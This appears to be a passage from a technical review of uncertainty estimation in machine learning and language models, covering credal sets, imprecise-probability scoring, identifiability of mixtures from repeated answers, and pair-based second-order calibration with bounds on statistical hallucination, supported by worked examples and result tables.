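But a model can meet the criterion with the wrong width if its mean is correct, because r is the rate in a group, not the true probability for one input. For the 100 officials for whom the earlier of two years is right half of the time, a model that always outputs Beta(1, 1) is epistemically calibrated, and so is one that always outputs Beta(100, 100), although every date is a fixed fact that neither model has learned. The criterion does detect a wrong mean among inputs with a given width, which is a form of grouping loss.

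To estimate the error, Hoarau groups inputs by the joint predictions of all ensemble members. The number of groups can grow exponentially with ensemble size, and many may be empty. On ten yes-or-no tasks made from the CIFAR-10 image dataset, two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network did well. Random forests, which average many decision trees, had the largest error among the methods suited to the test.

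### Why use a set?

A second-order distribution must assign a probability to every range of θ, even when there is no evidence. Even a flat distribution is not fully neutral, because it implies a 2/3 chance that two tosses of an unknown coin will agree. It also depends on which quantity we choose to make it flat over, since a flat distribution over θ² is not flat over θ.

A credal set avoids these commitments. The set containing only 0.5 expresses knowledge that the coin is fair, and the interval from 0 to 1 expresses complete ignorance of its bias. In *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that someone whose evidence does not favour one probability over another should suspend judgement between them. Replacing them with their average would settle a question that the evidence leaves open. He also wanted the set to be convex, so that any weighted average of two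 permissible probabilities is also permissible.

The statistician Peter Walley interpreted the bounds as betting prices in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the coin lands heads. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the least they would accept to sell one. Someone who knows the coin is fair would buy or sell at 50p. Someone who knows nothing about the coin can reasonably refuse to pay anything for a ticket or to sell one for less than £1. A theory with precise probabilities requires each person to name a single price for both buying and selling.

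Someone who starts with the set of all possible priors never learns, because however much data they see, the set includes priors that the data barely change. After ten heads in ten tosses, for example, a Beta(1, 1000) prior still gives heads a probability of about 1%. Walley's later model for counts limits the strength of the priors to a fixed number s of imaginary tosses. After n heads in N tosses, its interval for the probability of heads runs from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s). With s = 2, five heads in ten tosses give 0.42 to 0.58, and 500 in 1,000 give 0.499 to 0.501. The interval narrows with more data, as it should, but its width also depends on the choice of s.

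Convexity is also awkward for questions of fact. If all documents agree on the official's birth year, p* puts all its probability on either 1812 or 1813. The smallest convex set containing both of these distributions also contains the 50/50 split, which we know is not p*.

### Measuring a set

The common entropy measures use the largest and smallest entropy of any distribution in the set, called the upper and lower entropy. Researchers often treat the upper entropy as the total uncertainty, the lower entropy as the aleatoric part and the difference as the epistemic part. The table gives these values, in nats, for six sets of probabilities for one of two answers.

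| Set | Upper entropy | Lower entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 to 0.5, or 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The first two rows give the intended results. The next two intervals are equally wide, but the entropy difference for one is 25 times that for the other. Mutual information varies similarly for equal gaps between predictors. In the last row, doubling the width of the set does not change the result, because the added distributions neither raise the maximum entropy nor lower the minimum.

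Treating the lower entropy as the aleatoric uncertainty is also questionable. If the set contains p*, the true entropy could lie anywhere between the two bounds. The difference between the bounds then measures how poorly we know that entropy, not how much the prediction would improve if we learned p*.

One alternative is to measure the size of the set directly. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) uses total variation distance, which equals the width of the interval when there are two possible answers. It gives intervals of equal width the same value and wider intervals a higher one, but it does not estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

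A set that contains p* can also give a tighter upper limit on reducible loss than the prediction alone. The reducible loss of a prediction p is at most the largest KL divergence from a member of the set to p. For a 50/50 prediction, this limit is 0 nats if the set contains only 0.5, 0.02 nats if it runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.69 nats if it runs from 0 to 1.

All of this depends on the set containing p*. Barber's theorem shows that data with one answer per question cannot guarantee that a narrow interval contains p* unless questions repeat or the answers are nearly certain. When neither condition holds, a narrow set requires assumptions about how questions resemble one another.

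### No single score rewards an honest set

Logarithmic loss rewards a forecaster for reporting an honest probability, but this approach fails for sets. A coin toss shows why. Take any scoring rule that treats heads and tails alike and gives each forecast one number as its penalty. The penalty for a forecast of exactly 0.5 is then the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, and so is the penalty for the interval from 0 to 1. If the interval has the smaller penalty, someone who knows that the coin is fair does better by claiming ignorance. If it has the larger penalty, someone who is ignorant does better by claiming to know that the coin is fair. If the two penalties are equal, neither person has a reason to be honest.

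Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, prove that no real-valued score is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts. They propose instead a score made of several numbers compared lexicographically, so that a later number matters only when the earlier ones tie. Such a score can strictly reward honesty if forecasters follow certain decision rules, such as choosing the option with the best worst case.

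Others have questioned what the result implies. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, would keep numerical scores but drop the requirement that a rational person's own opinion look strictly better to them than every alternative. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, by Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), the decision-maker tells forecasters in advance which methods might be used to reduce a set to a single forecast, then picks one at random, which can make honest reporting the forecasters' best strategy.

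These replies let a forecaster who already has a set report it truthfully. A network in training doesn't start with a set, so its training signal has to create one. An ordinary loss on single answers is the kind of real-valued score that the theorem covers.

### Where the width can come from

An ensemble can provide the set, which consists of the members' predictions and every weighted average of them. The set keeps the disagreement that averaging them into one prediction would remove, but it has no width when all members share the same gap or mistake.

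A set can also come from relative likelihood, by keeping every model under which the data are at least some fraction, say 15%, as probable as under the best model. If a coin lands heads on half its tosses, the set contains probabilities of heads from 0.22 to 0.78 after ten tosses and from 0.47 to 0.53 after 1,000. The set shrinks as data accumulate, and only the threshold is arbitrary.

For a language model, however, the result depends on which networks count as candidates. A sufficiently flexible network could change its answer about one unseen official without changing its fit to the training text. If we allow all such networks, the interval is 0 to 1 for every question missing from the data. The interval can narrow only if we restrict how the networks generalise.

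Human annotators can supply information that the original labels lack. Wang and Chau use the share of annotators who choose the top label as that label's minimum probability, and let the rest be divided among the labels in any way. If 70% of annotators label an image "cat", the set contains every distribution that gives "cat" a probability of at least 70%.

A network with two output heads then learns from this set. For each image, one head trains against the distribution in the set that makes its loss highest, and the other against the one that makes its loss lowest. The distance between the two predictions is the epistemic score. On CIFAR-10H, an image dataset with about 50 annotations per image, the method matched a five-network ensemble's accuracy of 87.0% and had a lower calibration error (2.9% versus 4.3%).

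But the score is closer to what this field usually calls aleatoric uncertainty. For an image that 70% of annotators label "cat", the optimistic head's best prediction is 100% "cat", and the pessimistic head's is 70% "cat", with the rest divided equally among the other labels. The distance between these predictions is 0.3, the share of annotators who disagreed with the majority. Fifty annotations are fairly strong evidence that opinions vary, yet the construction turns that variation into a wider set. Wang and Chau define epistemic uncertainty as doubt about which label distribution the annotations support. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the set contains the true distribution, which they acknowledge may not hold for a finite number of annotations.

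*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the two kinds of uncertainty from separate sources. Its text classifier has five heads that predict attributes such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. The range of their predictions gives an interval for each attribute, and their disagreement is the epistemic score. The aleatoric score comes from a separate output trained to predict how much human annotators disagree, as they might over whether "The waiter was efficient, I suppose" is praise.

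With a small encoder on restaurant reviews, that separate output had a correlation of 0.74 with annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.35 for the aleatoric estimate from an ordinary ensemble. The epistemic score's correlation with the classifier's errors rose only from 0.20 to 0.25. The larger gain was in estimating aleatoric uncertainty, for which the method had new labels.

The term "credal set" does not always refer to uncertainty about an answer. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025) examines how well models match the variety of human stories, using 500 prompts with ten human continuations each. Each point in its credal sets records how varied the stories for one prompt are in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. The sets therefore show how variety differs between prompts, rather than containing candidates for p* on any one prompt.

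### A language model that answers with a set

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) uses credal sets to decide when a language model should commit to a single answer. Five LoRA adapters are trained on one frozen model, with different ranks, learning rates, layers and resampled data. The lower and upper probabilities of an answer are the smallest and largest that any adapter gives it. The system commits to an answer only if its lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise, it rules out any answer whose upper probability is below another answer's lower probability and returns the rest.

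With two possible answers, the rule selects one if and only if every adapter assigns it the higher probability. The table shows the rule applied to the official born in 1812.

| Adapters' probabilities for 1812 | Range for 1812 | Range for 1813 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.55–0.95 | 0.05–0.45 | 1812 |
| From 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.45–0.95 | 0.05–0.55 | Both years |
| All 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1812 |
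| All 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1813 |

The rule responds to disagreement among the adapters rather than to their ignorance. In the third row the adapters are all close to guessing, but the system commits because they agree. In the last row they share a mistake. Manchingal and colleagues also give a version of the rule that depends on the penalty for errors. If the penalty for a wrong answer is κ times the reward for a right one, the system answers only when the lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ). With κ = 4, the threshold is 0.8, so the system would decline in the third row but still answer in the last.

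For open-ended questions, the system generates likely answers and groups those that every adapter classifies as equivalent. It then adds the total probability of the answers it did not generate to the upper bound of each group. Suppose an adapter gives "1812" a probability of 0.5, "in 1812" 0.2 and "1813" 0.1, which leaves 0.2 for answers the system did not generate. The two versions of 1812 total 0.7, but 1813 could have as much as 0.3. The wider bounds make the system more cautious when probability is scattered over many answers.

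Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, it committed 73% to 91% of the time and was right in 89% to 98% of those cases. The returned sets averaged 1.1 to 1.5 options. On CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a passage, the method committed on 31% to 48% of questions, but on only 4% to 8% when the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one.

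They attribute this drop mainly to unexplored probability, since the adapters' predictions scattered when the passage did not contain the answer. A single model's prediction can also be scattered. When entropy thresholds were set so that both methods answered equally often on intact passages, the averaged adapters still answered up to 8% of the corrupted questions, compared with up to 16% for the original model.

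The most useful comparison is with the same five adapters after averaging, because both methods then start from the same information. The table gives the AUC for detecting errors made by Gemma 2 (9B). The credal score is 1 minus the lower probability of the chosen answer.

| Dataset | Original model, entropy | Averaged adapters, entropy | Adapters, mutual information | Credal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
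| CoQA | 0.786 | 0.806 | 0.723 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.787 | 0.850 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 0.729 | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.833 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.866 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.942 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.762 | 0.834 | 0.815 | 0.830 |

The set helps on two of the five datasets and makes almost no difference on the others. The gains on those two don't show that it separates the two kinds of uncertainty, because the lower probability falls both when the adapters disagree and when they all give the answer a modest probability. Mutual information, which measures only the disagreement, was worse than the credal score on four datasets and about equal on the fifth.

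Manchingal and colleagues note that errors in the shared model can remain even when every adapter agrees. Adding adapters can only widen the set, but LoRA adapters recover only a small part of the disagreement among separately trained models, as the earlier comparison showed. A set or a second-order distribution can preserve information that averaging would discard, but it cannot add knowledge of p* that the data, the annotators or the separately trained predictors did not provide.

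## How many answers to the same question identify a mixture?

A second doctor's label for each X-ray can separate ambiguous scans from clear ones. But the true distributions for inputs that receive the same prediction can differ in many other ways, and two answers per input may not be enough to show how they vary.

Suppose the answers are yes or no, and let θ be the true probability of "yes" for an input. The mixing distribution gives the share of inputs in the group with each value of θ. Knowing it is enough to calculate the mutual-information term for the true distributions, which for a calibrated model is the average reducible loss over the group. Since Feller's work in 1943, statisticians have asked when data determine a mixing distribution, according to *A Criterion for Extending Continuous-Mixture Identifiability Results* (2025).

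### What each extra answer adds

Li, Rabani and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Arbitrary Statistical Mixtures of Discrete Distributions*, call k independent answers drawn from one true distribution a k-snapshot. The probability that j of the k answers are "yes" is

C(k, j) × average of θ^j (1 − θ)^(k−j),

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of k. Multiplying this out leaves no power of θ above the k-th. The probabilities therefore depend on the mixing distribution only through its first k moments, which are the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^k. Conversely, the average of θ^i is just the rate at which i answers to the same input are all "yes". So k answers per input fix the first k moments and nothing more.

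One answer identifies only the mean of the mixture, and a second also identifies the variance. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives an extreme example, in which many coins are each tossed twice and the four possible outcomes occur equally often. Any variation in bias would make the two tosses match more than half the time, so almost every coin must be close to fair, and even a coin that landed heads twice is probably close to fair.

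Usually, pairs leave more open. The table compares three mixtures, with the mutual-information term in nats.

| | Mixture A | Mixture B | Mixture C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of θ (share of inputs) | 0.3 (50%), 0.7 (50%) | 0.1 (20%), 0.6 (80%) | 0 (8%), 0.5 (84%), 1 (8%) |
| One answer is "yes" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two answers are both "yes" | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Three answers are all "yes" | 0.185 | 0.173 | 0.185 |
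| Four answers are all "yes" | 0.124 | 0.104 | 0.133 |
| Variance of θ | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Mutual information | 0.082 | 0.090 | 0.111 |

For A, the rate for two answers is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.29, and for B it is 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.29. No number of pairs can distinguish these mixtures. The variance is 0.29 − 0.5² = 0.04 in both, but the mutual-information term differs because it also depends on higher moments.

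Pairs still narrow the term a great deal. Single answers give only the mean, and if that is 0.5, the term can be anywhere from 0 to 0.69 nats. Pairs also give the variance, and if that is 0.04, the term must be between 0.082 (A) and 0.111 (C). Entropy is a concave function of the squared distance between θ and 0.5, so for a given variance the average entropy is highest when every θ is equally far from 0.5, as in A, and lowest when every θ is 0, 0.5 or 1, as in C.

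Measuring uncertainty with Brier entropy, 4θ(1 − θ), removes the remaining gap. This formula has no power of θ above θ², so pairs of answers determine its average exactly, and that average is 0.84 for all three mixtures. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two answers per input are enough for Brier entropy. For Shannon entropy, the number of answers their theorem requires grows roughly as 1/ε^1.4, where ε is the permitted error.

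### How many answers identify m components?

If the mixture has only m components, a finite number of answers per input can identify it. *Learning Mixtures of Arbitrary Distributions over Large Discrete Domains* (Rabani, Schulman and Swamy, 2012) proved this for answers from a finite list, and *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) extended it to answers of any kind. With 2m − 1 answers per input, no other mixture of m or fewer components fits the data. With 2m − 2, some mixtures can't be distinguished from another mixture of m or fewer components. Two components therefore require three answers, and A and B show how two can fail.

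Three yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish A from B. The cubic (θ − 0.1)(θ − 0.3)(θ − 0.6) is zero at every value of θ in A and B except 0.7, so its average is zero under B but not under A. The first three moments determine the average of any cubic, so A and B must differ in at least one of them. By the same argument, 2m − 1 answers are enough for mixtures of m components, because two such mixtures involve at most 2m values of θ and a polynomial of degree 2m − 1 can be zero at all but one of them.

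To see why two answers can fail, note that a pair contains zero, one or two "yes" answers, so each θ corresponds to a list of three probabilities. Any four lists of three numbers satisfy some linear relation. For the values in A and B, it is

0.2 × pairs(0.1) + 0.8 × pairs(0.6) = 0.5 × pairs(0.3) + 0.5 × pairs(0.7),

where pairs(θ) stands for the list belonging to θ. The left side is B and the right side is A. Any other four values of θ also give two mixtures that pairs cannot separate, so such cases are not rare coincidences.

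Three moments are also enough to calculate the components, using the idea behind Rabani and colleagues' algorithm. We look for a quadratic x² + bx + c whose roots are the two values of θ. It is zero at both, so its average over the mixture is zero, and so is the average of θ times the quadratic. For B, this gives

0.29 + 0.5b + c = 0 and 0.173 + 0.29b + 0.5c = 0.

The solution is b = −0.7 and c = 0.06, and the roots are 0.1 and 0.6. Replacing 0.173 with 0.185 gives the roots 0.3 and 0.7, the components of A.

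This calculation assumes that there are only two components. Mixture C has three, and it matches A on triples as well as pairs. In *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2016), a mixture of m components is "determined" if no other mixture, with any number of components, fits the data, and this requires 2m answers. A fourth answer separates A from C. But nobody knows in advance how many components a group of questions has. Without that knowledge, a third answer would not narrow the range of 0.082 to 0.111 nats if the truth were A.

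### Easier cases

The 2m − 1 rule covers the worst case. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott, 2020) calls it probably pessimistic in practice. Fewer answers are enough if the components differ from one another in enough ways.

One such condition is linear independence, which means that no component is a weighted sum of the others, even if weights can be negative. Vandermeulen and Scott show that three answers then identify the mixture, however many components it has, and that four determine it. With yes-or-no answers, the condition cannot hold for more than two components, because any θ is a weighted sum of any two others.

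*Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) covers the cases in between. If every set of r components is linearly independent, a mixture of m components is identifiable from (2m − 1)/(r − 1) answers per input, rounded up, and no smaller number is always enough. If the components are drawn at random from all distributions over d possible answers, the condition almost certainly holds with r equal to the smaller of d and m. For ten such components, the rule gives the following numbers.

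| Possible answers to each question | Answers needed per question |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 10 or more | 3 |

Open-ended questions may therefore need fewer repeated answers than yes-or-no questions do.

Two answers per input determine the mixture under a stronger condition, joint irreducibility. This condition means that a weighted sum of the components is never a valid distribution if any weight is negative. Mixture A doesn't meet it, because 1.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.9, which is a valid probability. The condition holds whenever each component gives some answer that the others never give.

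Questions of fact on which all documents agree are like this. If a group contains some officials born in 1812 and others born in 1813, each component puts all its probability on its own year, and two documents about the same official always match. Pairs of answers are also enough to identify the mixture at the opposite extreme, where writers split evenly on every question, because the variance of θ is then zero. Only groups that mix the two kinds of uncertainty remain ambiguous.

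### When is one answer enough?

A single observation per input can identify a mixture if the components have a known mathematical form. For example, if the heights of men and women each follow a bell curve, both curves can be recovered from the combined histogram, even if nobody recorded anyone's sex. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher cite Yakowitz and Spragins (1968) among those who established this for Gaussian mixtures. They also credit Teicher (1963) with a result for mixtures of binomial counts, which requires at least 2m − 1 trials per count. A count of "yes" answers summarises several answers, so Teicher's condition matches the rule for grouped answers.

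*Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) restates the general criterion that finite mixtures from a family are identifiable exactly when every finite set of its members is linearly independent. Single yes-or-no answers do not meet this criterion, because a fair coin is the average of a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails.

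A mixture can be unidentifiable even when its components come from a named family. *On the identifiability of Dirichlet mixture models* (2026) proves that unrestricted mixtures of Dirichlet distributions are not identifiable. For example, Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2) have densities 2θ and 2(1 − θ). Their even mixture has a density of 1 everywhere, so it is the same as the flat distribution, Beta(1, 1).

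A formula that links the answer probabilities for different inputs can make up for having only one answer per input. In a mixture of logistic regressions, each hidden group has its own weights, and the log-odds of "yes" are a weighted sum of the input's features. *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026) proves that one answer per input can identify such a mixture, under conditions that exclude groups with exactly opposite weights. If two such groups were equally common, the average probability of "yes" would be 50% for every input, the same as if each answer were a fair coin flip.

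The other route is to take several different measurements of each case. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, consider three measurements that are independent once the hidden class is known, as three symptoms might be for a given disease. They use a theorem by Kruskal to show that the classes are identifiable for almost all parameter values, provided the measurements have enough possible outcomes for the number of classes. The measurements can be of different kinds, so they don't have to be three answers to the same question.

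### Does text meet these conditions?

For text, nobody has a parametric formula for how answer probabilities vary among questions that a model cannot tell apart, and a large neural network is too flexible to provide one.

Documents look more promising as a source of several views. Topic models often treat a document as a bag of words drawn independently from its topic, so a document of K words is a K-snapshot. Li and colleagues use this as a standard example, and Ritchie and colleagues estimate topics from pairs of words in tweets. In real sentences, though, each word depends on the words before it.

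A more serious problem is that these repeats come from the same author. They can show how authors or topics differ, but epistemic uncertainty about a birth year depends on how p* differs between officials. An author who states an official's birth year three times will nearly always give the same year, whether or not historians agree on it. To learn about p* for the question, we need answers from different authors.

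Separate documents about the same official can supply these answers, but only if the writers did not copy from one another. Suppose that writers split evenly on every question in a group, so the variance of θ is zero, and that in 16% of pairs the second writer copied the first. Both answers are then "yes" with probability 0.84 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.29, the same as in mixture A, so copying makes a dispute look partly like a set of settled facts that the model has failed to learn.

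Repeats are also least common for officials whom few documents mention, and they would help most there because a model is more likely to be ignorant about those officials. Developers can instead collect several answers to each question and train on them.

### How many questions are needed?

Identifiability assumes unlimited inputs, each with a fixed number of answers. With limited data, sampling noise can hide a real difference between mixtures. Based on the probabilities of zero, one, two and three "yes" answers, about 1,000 inputs with three answers each would separate A from B by three standard errors. If every θ in both mixtures were half as far from 0.5, the difference in the third moment would shrink by a factor of eight, and the same separation would require about 68,000 inputs.

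The amount of data needed rises steeply with the number of components, m. Rabani and colleagues prove that when the number of answers per input is proportional to m, the number of inputs must grow exponentially with m, even for yes-or-no answers. Li and colleagues' algorithm recovers any m-component mixture to within ε from about (m/ε)^O(m²) snapshots of 2m − 1 answers each, where O(m²) means at most a constant times m². *Efficient Algorithms for Sparse Moment Problems without Separation* (2022) reduces the exponent to O(m). For both algorithms, the number of possible answers affects only how many single answers and pairs are needed, not how many longer snapshots. This helps with text, where many answers are possible.

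If there is no limit on the number of components, a fixed number of answers per question leaves an error that more questions cannot remove. Tian and colleagues measure this error as the average distance that probability must move along the scale from 0 to 1 to turn the estimated mixing distribution into the true one. They prove that with t answers per question, every estimator has an expected error above 1/(4t) for some mixing distribution. Guaranteeing an expected error of 0.01 or less therefore takes more than 25 answers per question. Only an infinite sequence of answers would determine every moment of the mixing distribution, which is the case de Finetti's theorem describes.

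The obvious estimate, the fraction of "yes" answers for each input, is much worse. For fair coins tossed twice, it assigns a quarter of them a heads probability of zero and another quarter a probability of one. The resulting mutual-information term is 0.35 nats when it should be zero. In general, with t answers per input, the error of this estimate falls only as 1/√t. Tian and colleagues instead estimate each moment from the whole collection and then search for a mixing distribution with matching moments, which reduces the error to about π/t plus a term for sampling noise. The noise term scales roughly as 3^t/√n for n inputs, so each extra answer per input requires about nine times as many inputs to keep it constant. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak et al., 2019) shows that choosing the mixing distribution that makes the data most probable also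 achieves an error of order 1/t, as long as t grows no faster than log n.

The variance takes far less data to estimate than the full mixing distribution. With 10,000 pairs from mixture A, the standard error of the variance is about 0.0025, so an estimate of 0.04 would put the true variance between about 0.035 and 0.045. If the mean is known to be 0.5, the mutual-information term must then lie between 0.07 and 0.125 nats. This range is wider than it would be if the variance were known exactly, but it still puts epistemic uncertainty at less than a fifth of the 0.69 nats of total uncertainty.

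## What does training on several answers per question achieve?

Pairs of answers from different writers show how much p* varies across a group of questions, but a user with a single question needs an estimate of that variation from the model itself. Johnson and colleagues get this estimate by training the model to predict both answers in a pair.

### Predicting the second answer

Two people independently answer each training question x, giving y₁ and y₂. The model reads the question followed by both answers, and its loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on each:

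−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁).

A model trained on two answers per question predicts the first answer from the question alone, but it can use the first answer to predict the second. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student copying from a neighbour, which helps only if the student does not already know the answer.

Suppose half of a group of officials were born in 1812 and half in 1813, and the model gives each year a 50% probability for every official. Its loss on the first answer is 0.69 nats. Documents about the same official always agree, so a model that copies the year has zero loss on the second answer. On the spelling question, one writer's "gray" does not help to predict another writer's choice, so the loss on the second answer is also 0.69 nats. Training therefore rewards copying only where the first answer contains something the model has not learned.

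After training, the user can take an answer y and compare two probabilities from the same model, without needing a second person. The first is p(y), the probability of y as a first answer. The second is p(y | y), the probability of y as a second answer when the first was also y.

### Pairs and second-order calibration

A model is calibrated on pairs if, among all questions that receive the same prediction, each pair of answers occurs at the predicted rate. The two people answer independently, so for any one question the rate of the pair (y, y′) is p*(y) p*(y′). For the whole group, then,

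p(y, y′) = average of p*(y) p*(y′).

The prediction for a single answer, p(y), is the average of p*(y). Subtracting the product of the two single predictions gives

p(y, y′) − p(y) p(y′) = covariance of p*(y) and p*(y′) across the group.

Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if the averages and covariances it outputs match those of p* within each group. The formula turns any model calibrated on pairs into a second-order calibrated one, and adding p(y) p(y′) back reverses the step, so the two properties are equivalent. A developer can therefore use ordinary methods to calibrate the model on pairs, without observing p*.

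Second-order calibration is stricter than Hoarau's epistemic calibration. Both Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) are epistemically calibrated for the 100 officials whose birth years a model had not learned. Beta(1, 1) implies that two documents about the same official agree 67% of the time, and Beta(100, 100) implies 50%. The documents actually agree every time, so neither output is second-order calibrated.

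### Corrected variance and the confidence ratio

Two measures follow from p(y) and p(y | y). The corrected variance is

V(y) = p(y) [p(y | y) − p(y)],

and the confidence ratio is

C(y) = p(y) / p(y | y).

If the model is calibrated on pairs, V is the variance of p*(y) across the group, which is also the average squared error of p(y). C is 1 if p(y) is exactly right for every question in the group, and lower otherwise. The table gives V and C for three groups of questions on which the model predicts 50%.

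| True probability of y | p(y \| y) | Corrected variance | Confidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every question | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 or 0.7, equally often | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| 0 or 1, equally often | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The second row is mixture A from the previous section, where both answers are y 29% of the time. Dividing 0.29 by 0.5 gives 0.58.

When V is small, p*(y) is close to the prediction for most questions in a group. For at least 95% of them, it lies within √(V/0.05) of the prediction, which is 0.045 if V is 0.0001. If V is 0.04, the distance is 0.89, which rules out almost nothing.

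Real models are never perfectly calibrated on pairs. For yes-or-no questions, Johnson and colleagues remove this assumption by using a separate calibration set of paired answers. Code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and let p be the predicted probability of "yes". Because the answers are independent, the average of

(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)

for a given question is (p* − p)². Pairs therefore provide an unbiased estimate of the model's squared error even though p* is unknown. With p = 0.5, the product is 0.25 when the answers match and −0.25 when they differ. In the second row of the table, 58% of pairs match, so the average is 0.04, as it should be.

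Comparing these products with the model's variance estimates shows how far the model underestimates its error. Johnson and colleagues then scale the variances up enough to give valid intervals for p* for any model and any data. This is how paired data avoid Barber's impossibility result. The guarantee holds on average over questions, and the method needs a minimum value for the estimated variance. A minimum that is too low can make every interval uselessly wide, while one that is too high gives every question the same width. Their demonstration used a million pairs.

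### A limit on impossible answers

With open-ended questions, a user may care less about the exact value of p*(y) than about whether it is zero. Johnson and colleagues call an answer y a *statistical hallucination* if p*(y) = 0, meaning that the people whom the model imitates would never give it. They prove that

share of answers that are statistical hallucinations ≤ 1 − average C.

To see why, note that p(y | y) is the average of p*(y)² divided by the average of p*(y). The confidence ratio is therefore

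C(y) = (average of p*(y))² / average of p*(y)².

If p*(y) is zero for a share h of the questions, this ratio is at most 1 − h, so h is at most 1 − C.

The bound is exact when p*(y) is either zero or a single positive value. In the last row of the table, 1 − C is 0.5, which is the fraction of questions for which y is impossible. In the second row, 1 − C is 0.14 although y is always possible. The bound overstates the risk there because C also falls when the model is uncertain how common a legitimate answer is.

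A system can use the ratio to filter its answers. If it gives only answers for which 1 − C is at most 0.05, at most 5% of them will be statistical hallucinations. This holds for any way of generating answers, including beam search and low-temperature sampling, if the model is calibrated on pairs and the choice of answer, including whether to answer at all, depends on the question only through the model's predictions. The second condition fails if, for instance, people keep only the answers to questions that a search engine could not resolve.

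A false statement is not necessarily a statistical hallucination. If 70% of documents repeat a misprinted birth year, that year is not a statistical hallucination, and the bound does not limit how often the model gives it.

### Images with many annotators

Johnson and colleagues tested the corrected variance on CIFAR-10H, the image dataset with at least 50 annotators per image. The task was to predict the distribution of annotators' labels. They first trained on 50,000 similar images with three labels each, then on 5,000 CIFAR-10H images, drawing two labels at random at each step. They tested on another 5,000 images.

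Their harder version of the task split each class into three arbitrary subclasses, which added aleatoric uncertainty, and scrambled the pixels in the centre of every image. The scrambling was the same for all images and could in principle be undone, so it left p* unchanged and added only epistemic uncertainty.

In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the squared error a method predicts and the actual squared error. An epinet is a small network with a random input, added to a single model to make it behave like an ensemble. SNGP is an architecture designed to respond to how far an input is from the training data.

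| Method | Calibration error | Predicted / actual squared error | Calibration error, harder task | Predicted / actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all uncertainty treated as epistemic | 0.076 | 0.142 / 0.065 | 0.521 | 0.682 / 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.039 | 0.014 / 0.053 | 0.134 | 0.014 / 0.148 |
| Evidential learning | 0.377 | 0.053 / 0.430 | 0.387 | 0.031 / 0.418 |
| Epinet | 0.056 | 0.015 / 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.087 / 0.163 |
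| SNGP | 0.048 | 0.005 / 0.052 | 0.112 | 0.033 / 0.145 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.018 | 0.052 / 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.134 / 0.154 |
| Pairs, SNGP | 0.009 | 0.054 / 0.052 | 0.011 | 0.153 / 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimated variance was the same on both tasks although its error nearly tripled, as happens when the members share their errors. The estimates from pair prediction followed the increase closely. The SNGP version of pair prediction also matched the ensemble's accuracy on the original images, classifying 94.9% of them correctly.

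The pair predictors' advantage over the ensemble comes mostly from cases where the networks fit badly. With the extra classes but no scrambling, the ensemble's calibration error was 0.020, close to the pair predictors' 0.009 and 0.010. With scrambling alone, the ensemble's error was 0.261, compared with 0.029 for pairs with SNGP and 0.056 for pairs with an ordinary network. But treating all uncertainty as epistemic gave an error of 0.051 in that case, because nearly all of it was epistemic.

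Each training step used a newly drawn pair of labels for each image, so the networks learned from all the labels. The experiment therefore does not show that two labels per image are enough. The comparison between methods is still fair, because the other methods trained on the same labels one at a time.

### Statements about the digits of π

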